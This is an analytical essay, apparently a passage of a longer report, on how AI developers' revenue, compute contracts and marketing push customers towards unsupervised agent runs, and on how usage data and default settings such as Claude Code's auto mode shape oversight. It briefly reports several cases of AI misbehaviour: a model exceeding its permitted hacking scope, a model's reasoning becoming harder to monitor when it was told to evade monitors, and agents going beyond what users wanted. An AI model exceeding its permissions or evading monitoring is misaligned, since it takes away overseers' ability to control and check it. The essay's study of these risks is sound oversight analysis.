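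Suppose a customer spends $1 million a year on agents, and a rival offers the same work for 20% less. If switching costs $300,000, the savings take 18 months to cover it, and by then prices may have changed again. Switching will probably cost more if the agents do more of the work without supervision, because fewer people in the company will know how the work gets done.

Buyers have noticed the risk of relying on a single supplier, and McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, treats the filing as a lesson in that risk. But customers can still leave. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating", and considered some open models just as good. Rogers's view and Rolfes's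 advice are consistent if switching costs are still low but developers hope delegation will raise them.

### Compute commitments

Anthropic has to pay for much of its computing capacity whether or not customers use it. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts $630 billion in seven contracts and leases, and Anthropic cannot cancel $441 billion (70%) of that. Mowshowitz puts all its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic owes at least $269 billion to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). These three also resell Claude, and sales through them made up about 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year. So the companies that supply its computing capacity also have reasons to want customers to use its agents heavily.

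Franzen reports that one equipment lease alone requires Anthropic to pay about $125.2 billion in rent over five years, or about $25 billion a year. To cover that, Anthropic would have to sell 125 million runs a year at $200 each. If it sold only short answers at 5.6 cents each, it would have to sell nearly 450 billion a year, more than 50 for every person on Earth. Failing to meet certain obligations could also put it in default on other agreements.

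Contracts like these can raise the cost of restraint. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing, so a $200 run corresponds to about $96 of computing. Serving the run probably costs less than $96, because the ratio includes the cost of training new models, as Lorica notes. If Anthropic rented computers only when it needed them, refusing the run would lose it $200 of revenue but save it about $96. If it has already paid for computers that would otherwise stand idle, refusing the run loses it the whole $200.

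But when all the computers are in use and other customers are waiting, refusing a run loses a developer almost no revenue, because someone else buys the time. Anthropic has often been in this position. It told investors that demand exceeded the computing power available to it, and that cloud providers had at times been unwilling to supply as much as it wanted. While the shortage lasts, a developer has little reason to persuade customers to run agents for longer. It has little reason to prefer supervised work either, since the next customer may run an equally autonomous agent. If the capacity Anthropic has ordered arrives faster than demand grows, the shortage will ease, and Anthropic will have idle computers that it still has to pay for.

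### Branwen's argument that agents outcompete tools

The writer Gwern Branwen predicted this kind of pull years before anyone sold coding agents. Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* responded to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, who had distinguished tools from agents. A tool works out the best action and displays it, while an agent carries it out. Google Maps is a tool in this sense, because it suggests a route and the driver decides. Karnofsky thought that a very capable AI could remain a tool, and that this would make it much safer.

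Branwen replied that tools would lose out for two reasons. The economic reason rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the limits of speeding up one part of a process. If a job takes a person ten hours, and a machine could do all of it except one hour of checking, a machine that works ten times as fast cuts the total to 1.9 hours. One that works 100 times as fast cuts it to 1.09 hours, and even an infinitely fast one leaves the hour of checking. Checking takes up 10% of the original job but 92% of the job done with the 100-times-faster machine, so the customer's proportional gain from removing the person grows as the machine gets faster.

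Branwen adds that people want results more than advice. A human check also becomes less useful over time, because people who mostly approve a machine's choices become less able to correct them. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, strong players at first picked most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Branwen, games were increasingly decided by the human partners' mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

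The other reason is that acting makes an AI more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to think and when to use outside software should learn more from the same resources than one that can't make these choices. Similarly, a medical trial that researchers can stop once the answer is clear often needs only a fraction of the patients of a fixed-size trial. Branwen also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only report, and so behave as a tool.

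Branwen states that the proof holds only if the agent has learned when not to act. A customer who doubts that it has may reasonably prefer a tool. The claim about intelligence is also open to question for present-day models, which acquired much of their ability by predicting fixed collections of text. An agent can be a fairly simple harness around such a model. The economic argument does not depend on that claim, and it fits what developers now do. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a more recent page on the site If Anyone Builds It, also says that developers are making AIs agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

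Branwen argued that competition among customers puts pressure on developers to sell autonomy. If one software company lets its agents work overnight and finishes sooner, its rivals will want to do the same, and an AI developer that refuses may lose those customers to another. Branwen allowed that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but thought the pressure would always be there. Developers feel it only if customers can switch to another developer or do the work without AI at an acceptable cost.

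### Incentives against autonomy

Flat-rate subscriptions reverse the effect of billing by the token, because the customer pays the same however long the agent runs. If a plan costs $200 a month and each long run uses $96 of computing, the developer loses money from the third run onwards. The developer then has reason to cap usage or to keep outside harnesses off its subscriptions. Anthropic has done both, the second in April 2026. The incentive to limit use is stronger than the incentive to promote autonomy when a plan has many heavy users and the developer cannot charge them extra.

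Flat-rate subscriptions give developers only a limited incentive to restrain agents. Subscriptions of all kinds brought in only about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. A developer may even accept a loss on some subscribers as marketing. As 华尔街见闻 recounts from the prospectus, programmers often adopt Claude on their own and then persuade their employers to buy it, and the employers' use of agents is mostly metered. When computers are scarce, a developer can limit its flat-rate subscribers and sell the freed capacity to employers by the token, which stops some agents early so that others can keep running.

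Customers who pay by the token have the opposite complaint, that agents cost too much. Morningstar's interviewer describes companies complaining that their bills had gone from almost nothing to $10 million because the total depended on what individual programmers did. Rolfes replies that Uber, for example, reportedly balked at its bill. A consultant told Axios about a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. This second-hand story should be treated with caution, since the sum would equal about 13% of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and almost a third of it in the first. The smaller cases are more believable. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicted that a stock market listing would impose the financial discipline that business customers also wanted from their AI projects.

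Complaints about cost outweigh a developer's financial incentive to sell autonomy when a customer would otherwise cut spending or leave. Developers usually respond with budgets, cheaper models and warnings about large bills. A budget shortens unattended runs by stopping an agent after it has spent a certain amount, but nobody has to check what the agent does before then. A cheaper model may lengthen unattended runs, because the same budget buys more steps.

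Buyers who want control have a more direct effect. Two hours of supervision by the programmer who costs $100 an hour would cost the employer $200. If that supervision could prevent a $100,000 mistake, it is worthwhile as long as it lowers the chance of the mistake by more than 1 in 500. An employer will happily leave the agent alone with an experimental program on a spare computer, where a mistake costs little, but will insist on approvals for a bank's payment system, where a mistake could cost millions.

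A developer that wants the bank's business has to offer those approvals. Large customers have the leverage to demand them. Anthropic's five largest brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion each on average. But the developer can usually satisfy such customers with a setting that applies only to them, and keep selling autonomy to everyone else. Good controls can also persuade a cautious buyer to give an agent work that the buyer would otherwise have kept for its staff. Demand for control therefore restrains a whole product only when most buyers share it, or when the developer cannot offer separate settings.

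Liability matters most when the harm falls on someone who never agreed to the developer's contract. Franzen reports that Anthropic told investors it remains unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organization that deploys it, and whether contractual limits on liability will hold up. If courts enforce those limits and hold the deploying company responsible, an accident does the developer little harm beyond damaging its reputation. If courts make developers pay damages, every unsupervised run carries an expected cost, and developers would want approvals wherever that cost exceeds the profit on the run. The uncertainty gives developers some reason for care, especially in fields such as medicine, where a single claim can be large.

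Anthropic also warned that a severe enough AI incident could exceed the insurance industry's capacity to pay. Insurers normally charge more to cover dangerous conduct and may require precautions first. Where no insurance is available, companies don't face this pressure, but they and the people they harm bear the whole loss.

The risk of losing its value in a catastrophe can be a powerful reason for a company as valuable as Anthropic to limit autonomy. Dina cites reports from before the company's listing that it was expected to be worth between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. Suppose that limits on autonomy would cost the company $700 million in profit a year, and that a catastrophe would wipe out $1.5 trillion of shareholders' wealth. A purely selfish shareholder should want the limits if they lowered the yearly chance of the catastrophe by more than about 1 in 2,100, because the expected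 savings would then exceed the lost profit.

Fear of ruin has three weaknesses as an incentive for restraint. First, the probability of ruin is too small to measure confidently, so executives under pressure to grow can easily assume it is even smaller. Second, shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage is no worse for them than one that does $1.5 trillion. Third, a catastrophe at one developer could bring down the value of all of them, so each bears the full cost of its own restraint while its rivals share the benefit. Fear of ruin outweighs the incentive to sell autonomy when executives think the danger is real and would come from their own agents.

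Concern for their reputation also gives developers a reason to prevent ordinary accidents. Rolfes considers keeping customers' trust another of Anthropic's main hurdles. An agent that deletes a large customer's data gives the developer bad publicity, and the developer may lose that customer. But if agents make many small mistakes that nobody traces back to the model, the developer's reputation hardly suffers. So concern for reputation outweighs the incentive to sell autonomy when accidents are conspicuous, people can attribute them to one developer, and they frighten customers who are able to leave.

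Whether executives can act on any of these reasons depends on who can remove them. Armstrong expected investors to remove leaders who are too cautious, but this would be difficult at Anthropic. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects the majority of the board. The founders could therefore give up revenue for safety without shareholders removing them, but Anthropic would still need money to pay for its computers.

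## How developers advertise autonomy

Frontier developers use their launch and product pages to persuade customers that an agent can do a long job on its own, because customers won't hand over the job unless they believe this. A company chooses the words and examples on these pages, so they are good evidence of what it wants customers to do, but much weaker evidence of what customers do. Someone who reads that a model can work overnight may still check each step.

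### Anthropic's offer of work that lasts for days

*Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its strongest public model, advertises that the model works on ambiguous problems for days and directs subagents, which are other agents that each do part of the job. In Anthropic's own tests, the model coordinated hundreds of subagents and sometimes more than a thousand. Anthropic also says the model checks its own work on long runs by building controls and flagging results that don't reproduce, which is checking that a supervisor would otherwise do.

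The user has almost no role in these descriptions, and nobody could closely follow a thousand subagents. If each subagent took one action a minute and a person needed five seconds to check an action, the person could check 12 of every 1,000 actions. On Feng and colleagues' five-level scale, the user of such a system is an observer, or at most an approver of a few selected steps.

Anthropic's stated limits concern misuse. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and that Fable's safeguards allow it to offer the model to everyone. These safeguards pass many questions about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models. Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. The product page sets no limit on how long a customer should let the model work unsupervised,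 though Anthropic refers readers to a separate safety report.

For a buyer planning a run of several days, the product page's table of test results is probably a better guide to how much to delegate than the number of subagents. On the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects, Fable 5.2 produced work at least as good as a professional's 41.3% of the time. That is about twice the score of any other model in the table, but about 59% of the projects still fell short of the professional standard.

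Anthropic says more about the human role in its guides for users. *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*, a guide to using an earlier model in the company's agent for office work, compares the model to a highly capable colleague. The user explains the situation, agrees on what a strong result looks like and lets the colleague work. "Less of your time goes to checking each step," Anthropic writes, so more can go to deciding what the work should be. This advice is reasonable for a report that the user will read before anyone else does, but worse for emails or payments, which take effect before the user sees the result.

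Anthropic also publishes customer stories. *Working at the frontier* (2026) is about Cognition, the start-up that makes the coding agent Devin. Silas Alberti, who leads research there, has tested nearly every Claude model in Devin, and Anthropic presents Fable 5 as the first that Alberti would trust to run overnight.

A companion article, also called *Working at the frontier*, covers the Japanese internet company Rakuten. Under a heading about agents that run for hours "unattended", Anthropic describes the difficulty of setting up agents to succeed with "minimal oversight". Kaji, who builds agents at Rakuten, recalls that earlier models could lose a lot of time if they started in the wrong direction. But Anthropic also includes a useful warning about the limits of delegation in this advertisement. It writes that adding agents doesn't add judgment, and that the faster agents run, the more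 an organisation's progress depends on a person "closing the loop".

### Longer runs without better alignment

Anthropic's tests suggest that Fable 5 became suitable for overnight work because it was more competent than earlier models, not because it was better aligned, meaning that its conduct more closely matched what its developers and users intend. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Fable 5's lead over the company's other models grew with the length and complexity of the task. It also reported that the model's level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception or cooperation with misuse, was low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model.

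In its safety report, Anthropic found Fable 5 about as good as its recent models at resisting attacks on agents. The model did achieve the best result so far on an outside test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

A competent agent makes fewer mistakes, which is a good reason to delegate more to it. But if the rate of misconduct stays the same, longer runs are riskier. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of doing something unauthorised in each hour of work. The chance that it does so at least once in a run of *h* hours is 1 − 0.99ʰ, which is about 8% over an eight-hour night and just over 50% over three days. The 1% is invented, and real risks are not spread evenly over time, but a customer who moves from one-hour runs to three-day runs still needs a much better-behaved model to keep the risk of each run the same.

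### OpenAI's use of alignment as a selling point

OpenAI made alignment part of its sales pitch in September 2026. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its new flagship, called the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and told users they could delegate tasks "with greater confidence" in its judgment. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that OpenAI researcher Mia Glaese said at a briefing that she expected people to delegate much more complex work and direct it "at a much higher level". OpenAI also defines its long-term goal as building "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

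OpenAI advertises Astra for tasks such as filling in forms, updating customer records, organising calendars and installing software. Astra does them by operating the screen, as a person would. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that this removes the need to write a separate connection to each program. That makes agents easier to adopt, but the connections also limited what an agent could reach, so one connected only to a calendar could damage only the calendar. An agent that operates a whole desktop can potentially reach everything its user can.

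OpenAI describes the human role in more detail than Anthropic does on its product page. Astra asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it can continue with other parts of the work while it waits. If the user doesn't answer, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate, but waits for input on "consequential decisions". This makes the user an approver, but the model judges which decisions are consequential. In Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised a different kind of initiative. He had asked about a supply chain for chips, and Astra could point out a part of it that he hadn't thought to ask about. Volunteering information is much safer than taking an action nobody requested, because the user can ignore the information.

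OpenAI's stated limits also concern autonomy more directly. Automated monitors check the model's reasoning and actions, and stop activity that may be unauthorised. A ChatGPT or Codex user may then have to review the action before work continues, while a task run through OpenAI's API stops. OpenAI concedes that these checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work. It also launched Astra with access off for large organisations until their administrators enabled it.

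About a week later OpenAI published a version of the pitch for businesses, also called *GPT-6 Astra*. It says that giving AI access to business systems "requires confidence in how it will act", and offers Astra's alignment as grounds for that confidence. Administrators can restrict the agent to approved websites and programs and require approval before consequential actions. OpenAI suggests that teams start with a limited configuration and "expand access over time". Starting small is prudent, but OpenAI doesn't say what results should justify expanding access, or when teams should reduce it again.

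### What the safety figures support

OpenAI cites measurements to support its claims about alignment. One test used computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, such as exposing confidential information, sharing a dashboard too widely or deleting data. OpenAI ran its models with and without automated review, a separate check of actions that may be unsafe. The last column is calculated from OpenAI's results.

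| Set-up | GPT-5.6 Sol, unintended outcomes | GPT-6 Astra, unintended outcomes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without automated review | 22.0% | 2.4% | 89% |
| Model with automated review | 4.3% | 1.8% | 58% |

OpenAI gives businesses the 89% figure and adds that confirmation and automated review improved both models further. It also says that Codex and ChatGPT Work users normally have such protections. The 89% figure is correct, but it compares the models without those protections, so the 58% reduction better indicates what these users gain by changing models.

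The difference matters to a customer deciding whether to stop supervising an agent. Suppose a person supervising Sol caught 80% of its unintended outcomes. Without automated review, Sol produces unintended outcomes in 22% of tasks, so 4.4% of tasks would still have one, compared with 2.4% for an unsupervised Astra. The customer would be safer switching to Astra and giving up supervision. With automated review, the rates would be 0.86% for the supervised Sol and 1.8% for the unsupervised Astra, so the same switch would make an unintended outcome about twice as likely.

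Replacing a supervised old model with an unsupervised new one reduces accidents only if the new model prevents a larger share of them than the supervisor caught. The break-even point is 89% in the first row of the table and 58% in the second. The calculation leaves out the value of the supervisor's time and the option of supervising the new model, which is better for cautious customers. Accidents should also be rarer on ordinary tasks than on ones chosen to provoke them.

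OpenAI reports, near the top of the launch page, a test it designed in response to an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It gave models difficult or impossible hacking tasks to see whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. Without its production safeguards, Sol exceeded its permission 48% of the time, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement in conduct that matters when nobody is watching, but a score of zero doesn't prove that the true failure rate is zero. If a model passes 100 independent trials, for example, a failure rate of 3% is still just about plausible. At that rate, a company that ran a million such tasks would see 30,000 failures.

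OpenAI also reports that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that told the models to evade monitoring. OpenAI attributes this to Astra's greater control over what it writes on simpler tasks, and to its ability to solve problems with fewer written steps. Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require. Even so, OpenAI was asking customers to trust Astra's judgment more while one way of checking it had become weaker.

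Advertising an agent's alignment is honest and useful when the measurements resemble the buyer's own situation and the seller states the remaining risk. A buyer choosing between two agents should know which one deletes files less often. Such advertising can also reward safety work, because a developer that trains a better-behaved model wins customers. If developers could not mention alignment, they would compete only on speed, price and capability.

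It encourages too much delegation when buyers cut supervision by more than the improvement justifies, which is easy to do if they see only a percentage reduction or assume that a result from one harness applies to another. A firm that builds its own harness around Astra may have neither the automated review nor the approval rules in OpenAI's own products. Giving the agent more tasks can also cancel the improvement by itself. With review in place, Sol had unintended outcomes about 2.4 times as often as Astra, so a customer who gives Astra three times as many tasks of the same kind should expect more unintended outcomes in total than it had with Sol.

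A model that behaves well can still be a poor choice for unattended work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) presented Astra as a model "for your hardest projects". Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that early testers encountered unproductive loops and tasks that ended too soon. OpenAI believed that some of the testers had missed last-minute improvements, and acknowledged that the experience could still get better. Without supervision, a loop that a user could have stopped within minutes can run up a bill all night, and the user may mistake a task that ended early for a finished one.

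Google used gentler language when it introduced its coding agent Jules in May 2025. It described Jules as an "asynchronous" agent that works on a cloud computer while the programmer does something else. It also told programmers that they could change the agent's plan before, during and after the work. The comparison with Anthropic and OpenAI is not quite fair, because models could do much less in 2025 and Google had less autonomy to advertise.

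### What the companies disclose elsewhere

The 2025 AI Agent Index lets readers compare the autonomy that companies sell with the safety evidence they publish. Using public information and correspondence with developers, Staufer and colleagues recorded the same categories of information about each of 30 agents: its origins, design, capabilities, dealings with other systems and safety features. They rated autonomy on Feng and colleagues' five levels and judged that 13 of the agents had frontier levels of autonomy. Of those 13, only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use came with published safety evaluations of the agent itself.

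A buyer can't tell from a report on the model alone how often the finished product will delete the wrong folder. Of the 30 agents in the index, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about outside testing.

The index measures disclosure, however, and a company may test an agent thoroughly without publishing anything. The ratings also depend partly on how developers describe their products, so a company that exaggerates could make its agents look more autonomous than those of a company that doesn't. The index stops at the end of 2025, before the launches of Fable 5 and Astra, which both came with safety reports.

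Frontier developers made all four of the agents with published evaluations, so the companies with the most to gain from autonomy were also the most open about its risks. This openness suggests that they do not simply advertise autonomy and hide its dangers, but it does not show that they restrain autonomy.

In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that highly autonomous systems could cause harm. The warning by itself doesn't show much, because American securities law can make a company liable for omitting a material risk, so lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of, however unlikely. Advertising law forbids deceptive claims but generally doesn't require a company to list every risk beside every benefit. A company can therefore promote autonomy to customers and warn investors about it without contradicting itself, just as a carmaker can advertise speed to drivers and warn shareholders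 about lawsuits over crashes.

The warning shows that Anthropic has considered harm from autonomy and thinks investors should know about it. Customers have at least as much use for the information, because they decide what the agent may do. The Fable 5.2 product page mentions hackers and biological weapons, but not the danger of leaving the model to work unsupervised for days.

### The argument that risk grows with ceded control

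*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research and the marketing of agents to set out what companies offer at each level of autonomy. The levels depend on how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between paths that a programmer has written, selects tools and their inputs, and decides whether to take another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

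Mitchell and colleagues then consider how each level of autonomy affects values such as safety, privacy, accuracy and trust. Autonomy benefits some of these values and saves people time, but the risks to people increase as the user cedes control. An agent needs access to someone's email and files to act for them, so it can expose more private information. It can also act on an error before anybody notices, and later steps can build on the mistake. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that systems which keep some human control offer a better balance of benefit and risk, and that nobody should develop fully autonomous ones.

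In 1980, American warning computers falsely indicated that Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by checking the alert against other warning systems. A fully automatic system might have launched a response.

Product marketing shows which abilities companies are selling and which benefits they claim, so it is a suitable source for the first part of this argument, but it can't establish how often agents do harm. The claim that risk grows with autonomy is most convincing for the worst case, since an agent with more control can do more damage if it goes wrong. The average risk could still fall as autonomy grows. If a model makes fewer errors than the person checking it, requiring approval at every step may add mistakes, as Branwen argued about human partners in computer chess.

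Astra had fewer unintended outcomes than its predecessor on the same tasks, so a more capable agent can be safer. But OpenAI expects its customers to delegate more complex work across more applications, where mistakes may be rarer but can also be larger.

The top level is also hard to apply to current products. Claude Code and Codex seem fully autonomous because they write and run new code every day. But Mitchell and colleagues are especially concerned about systems that do so beyond the constraints people have set, and a programmer can confine either product to a sandbox and require approvals. A ban on all coding agents would be drastic, but developers could fairly easily comply with a ban on only unconstrained ones and still sell runs that last for days.

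### Capability, demand and the example of start-ups

A developer can fairly say that its advertising helps buyers choose, since a model that works coherently for three days is more useful than one that loses track after an hour. But the developer also chooses which other details to report. Anthropic says that its newest models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, and that they helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so it matters little whether anyone watched the model write it. For a migration, a buyer would want to know how many hours the engineers spent directing and correcting the work. If a company says how long a model ran but not how much people helped, readers can easily overestimate how much the model did alone.

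Customer demand is a better defence. Programmers wanted agents that could work for longer before anyone advertised overnight runs, and Kaji's complaint about earlier models shows that at least one customer wanted more autonomy. Companies choose which customers to quote, so such stories can't show how common this wish is. But where the demand already exists, an advertisement may only affect which developer a customer buys autonomy from.

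This distinction helps identify promotion, which is an effort to get users to grant agents more autonomy. The statement that Fable 5.2 can work for days could serve either purpose. Anthropic's advice to Cowork users is stronger evidence of promotion, because it is addressed to people who already have the product and presents less checking as a benefit. OpenAI's suggestion that businesses widen an agent's access over time is similar, because it also steers existing customers towards less supervision.

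Start-ups have often made bolder claims than OpenAI and Anthropic, which usually claim less and publish test results with their claims. When Cognition introduced Devin in March 2024, it called the product the world's first "fully autonomous AI software engineer". In the same announcement, Cognition said Devin completed tasks "for you to review", which fits the approver level that Feng and colleagues gave it. In 2024 the start-up Artisan, which sells an AI sales agent, put up billboards that read "Stop Hiring Humans". In 2025 Manus said on its website that its agent got everything done "while you rest".

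So the objection is right about tone, at least for these three companies, which are among the most visible and may not be typical. But by 2026 the frontier developers were offering much the same thing. Anthropic's story about agents that work through the night differs little in substance from what Manus advertised a year earlier, except that Anthropic's models were far more capable of working that way.

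Frontier developers also help start-ups advertise autonomy. Anthropic wrote and published the story about Cognition's overnight runs. Alberti also appears on both of OpenAI's Astra pages, praising the model's work inside Devin. When a start-up persuades a customer to leave its agent running, the developer of the underlying model sells the tokens the agent uses. A frontier developer that disliked bold claims about autonomy could decline to feature the companies that make them, at very little risk to its revenue.

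## Default settings and the autonomy users actually grant

Customers decide how closely to watch their agents, whatever developers advertise, and many have loosened the settings since 2025. They may have wanted more autonomy, or the products may have encouraged them to grant it. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which can see how people use its agents.

### Anthropic's study of agents in use

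Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses two sources of data. One is interactive sessions in Claude Code, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish. The other is a sample of 998,481 tool calls from other companies' software that uses Claude through Anthropic's API. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably tell which calls belong to the same job.

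Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Anthropic suggests that it fell somewhat after mid-January partly because the number of users doubled, and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

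The near-doubling therefore applies to a very small part of use. Turn length is also an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model can do the same unsupervised work in a shorter turn. But the rise was smooth and did not jump with each new model. Anthropic takes this as a sign that it came from both better models and regular users who were coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks.

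Experienced users let the agent act without approval more often than new users did, but they also interrupted it more. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 used it in over 40%. Users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it happens and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

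This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish that experienced users correct the agent more often. A user in manual mode can refuse a command when the agent asks for approval, while a user on auto-approve has to interrupt to stop it. Some of the extra interruptions may therefore replace refusals, which the interruption rate doesn't count. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to stay, and they may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

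Claude also limited its own autonomy by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation.

In the API sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Claude made these classifications. Anthropic's researchers checked them and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats the estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. At least 27% of the calls, or about 270,000, had no human involvement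 that Anthropic could see, although customers may have reviewed some of the results later.

Human involvement was also less common on harder work, appearing in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Only 0.8% of all calls, about 8,000 in the sample, seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But one bad irreversible action can do more damage than thousands of reversible ones.

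The study covers one developer's models over a few months. Nearly half of the API calls were for software engineering, where people can test an agent's work before using it. Anthropic sampled calls instead of agents, so agents that take many small steps count for more. Some of the riskiest actions were probably safety tests rather than real work. Privacy rules kept even Anthropic's researchers from reading the underlying records, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

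Anthropic also sells the product it studied, which is a reason to be careful with its interpretation of the figures, especially the claim that models are ready for more autonomy than they get. It is a weaker reason to doubt the figures themselves, since Anthropic pointed out that its estimate of human involvement was too high.

### Deployment overhang

Anthropic calls this gap a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. As evidence, it cites the smooth growth in the longest turns and its own employees' use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on the employees' hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

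Anthropic compares the length of Claude Code turns with test results from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable, because METR's figure is the time a human would need, not the time the model runs, and its tests involved no human interaction or real consequences.

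Whether a model can "handle" a task depends on what failure costs. Suppose delegating a five-hour task saves the user $200 if the agent succeeds and costs $300 in repairs if it fails. At a 50% success rate, the user loses $50 on average by delegating. The agent has to succeed more than 60% of the time for the user to save money on average. It is sensible for the user to do such tasks without the agent, but a comparison based on the 50% success rate would count them as tasks the model could handle but wasn't given the autonomy to do.

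Calling the gap an "overhang" can imply that it is waste and should be reduced. But some of it may be a safety margin, like the difference between the load a lift can bear and the load its operator permits. Some of it also came from Anthropic's own settings. During the study, Claude Code asked for approval by default, and Anthropic acknowledges that this pushed new users towards approving actions one by one. Anthropic could therefore reduce the overhang by changing the default, even if users did not trust the agent any more than before.

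Anthropic did not recommend this in February, when it called for monitoring agents in use and for better ways to intervene. In August, when it announced that auto mode would become the default, Anthropic argued that the change made it more practical to leave models built for long tasks running for hours. The announcement doesn't mention an overhang, but it similarly implies that the model can do more than approvals allow. That is a good reason to remove approvals only if something else prevents the accidents that approvals would have prevented, and Anthropic offered separate evidence on that point.

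### A test for promotion

When a developer loosens a product, it may be promoting autonomy or accommodating users who already wanted it. Three questions help to tell these apart:

1. Who moved first? Users may have been working with less supervision, or asking to, before the developer made the change.
2. What is the default? This determines how much autonomy the agent has if the user never opens the settings.
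3. Does the product prompt users to loosen it? A developer can offer a looser mode in a menu, or keep suggesting it while people work.

The default deserves the most weight. If 30% of users want fewer approvals, an optional mode can satisfy them, but only a new default changes what happens to the other 70%. The February figures suggest how many people a default can affect. When Claude Code asked for approval by default, new users did not use full auto-approve in about 80% of sessions. Vonk (2026) had moved all his own work to auto mode by June, but he notes in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default also applies to people who never thought about it.

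### From manual approval to auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an optional research preview. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called the existing manual default "purposefully conservative" and said the default kept users from starting a large task and walking away, so some users had turned off permission checks entirely. Sid Chaudhary, head of product at Intempt, told InfoQ (2026) that auto mode let you "actually walk away".

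Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic considered auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been running Claude with no checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve each action.

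Five months later, on 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. Anthropic had evidence that many users already wanted fewer interruptions. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt.

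Anthropic also tested whether the change was safe. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They caught only six commands that auto mode missed, so adding human review to auto mode would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point, to 89.6%.

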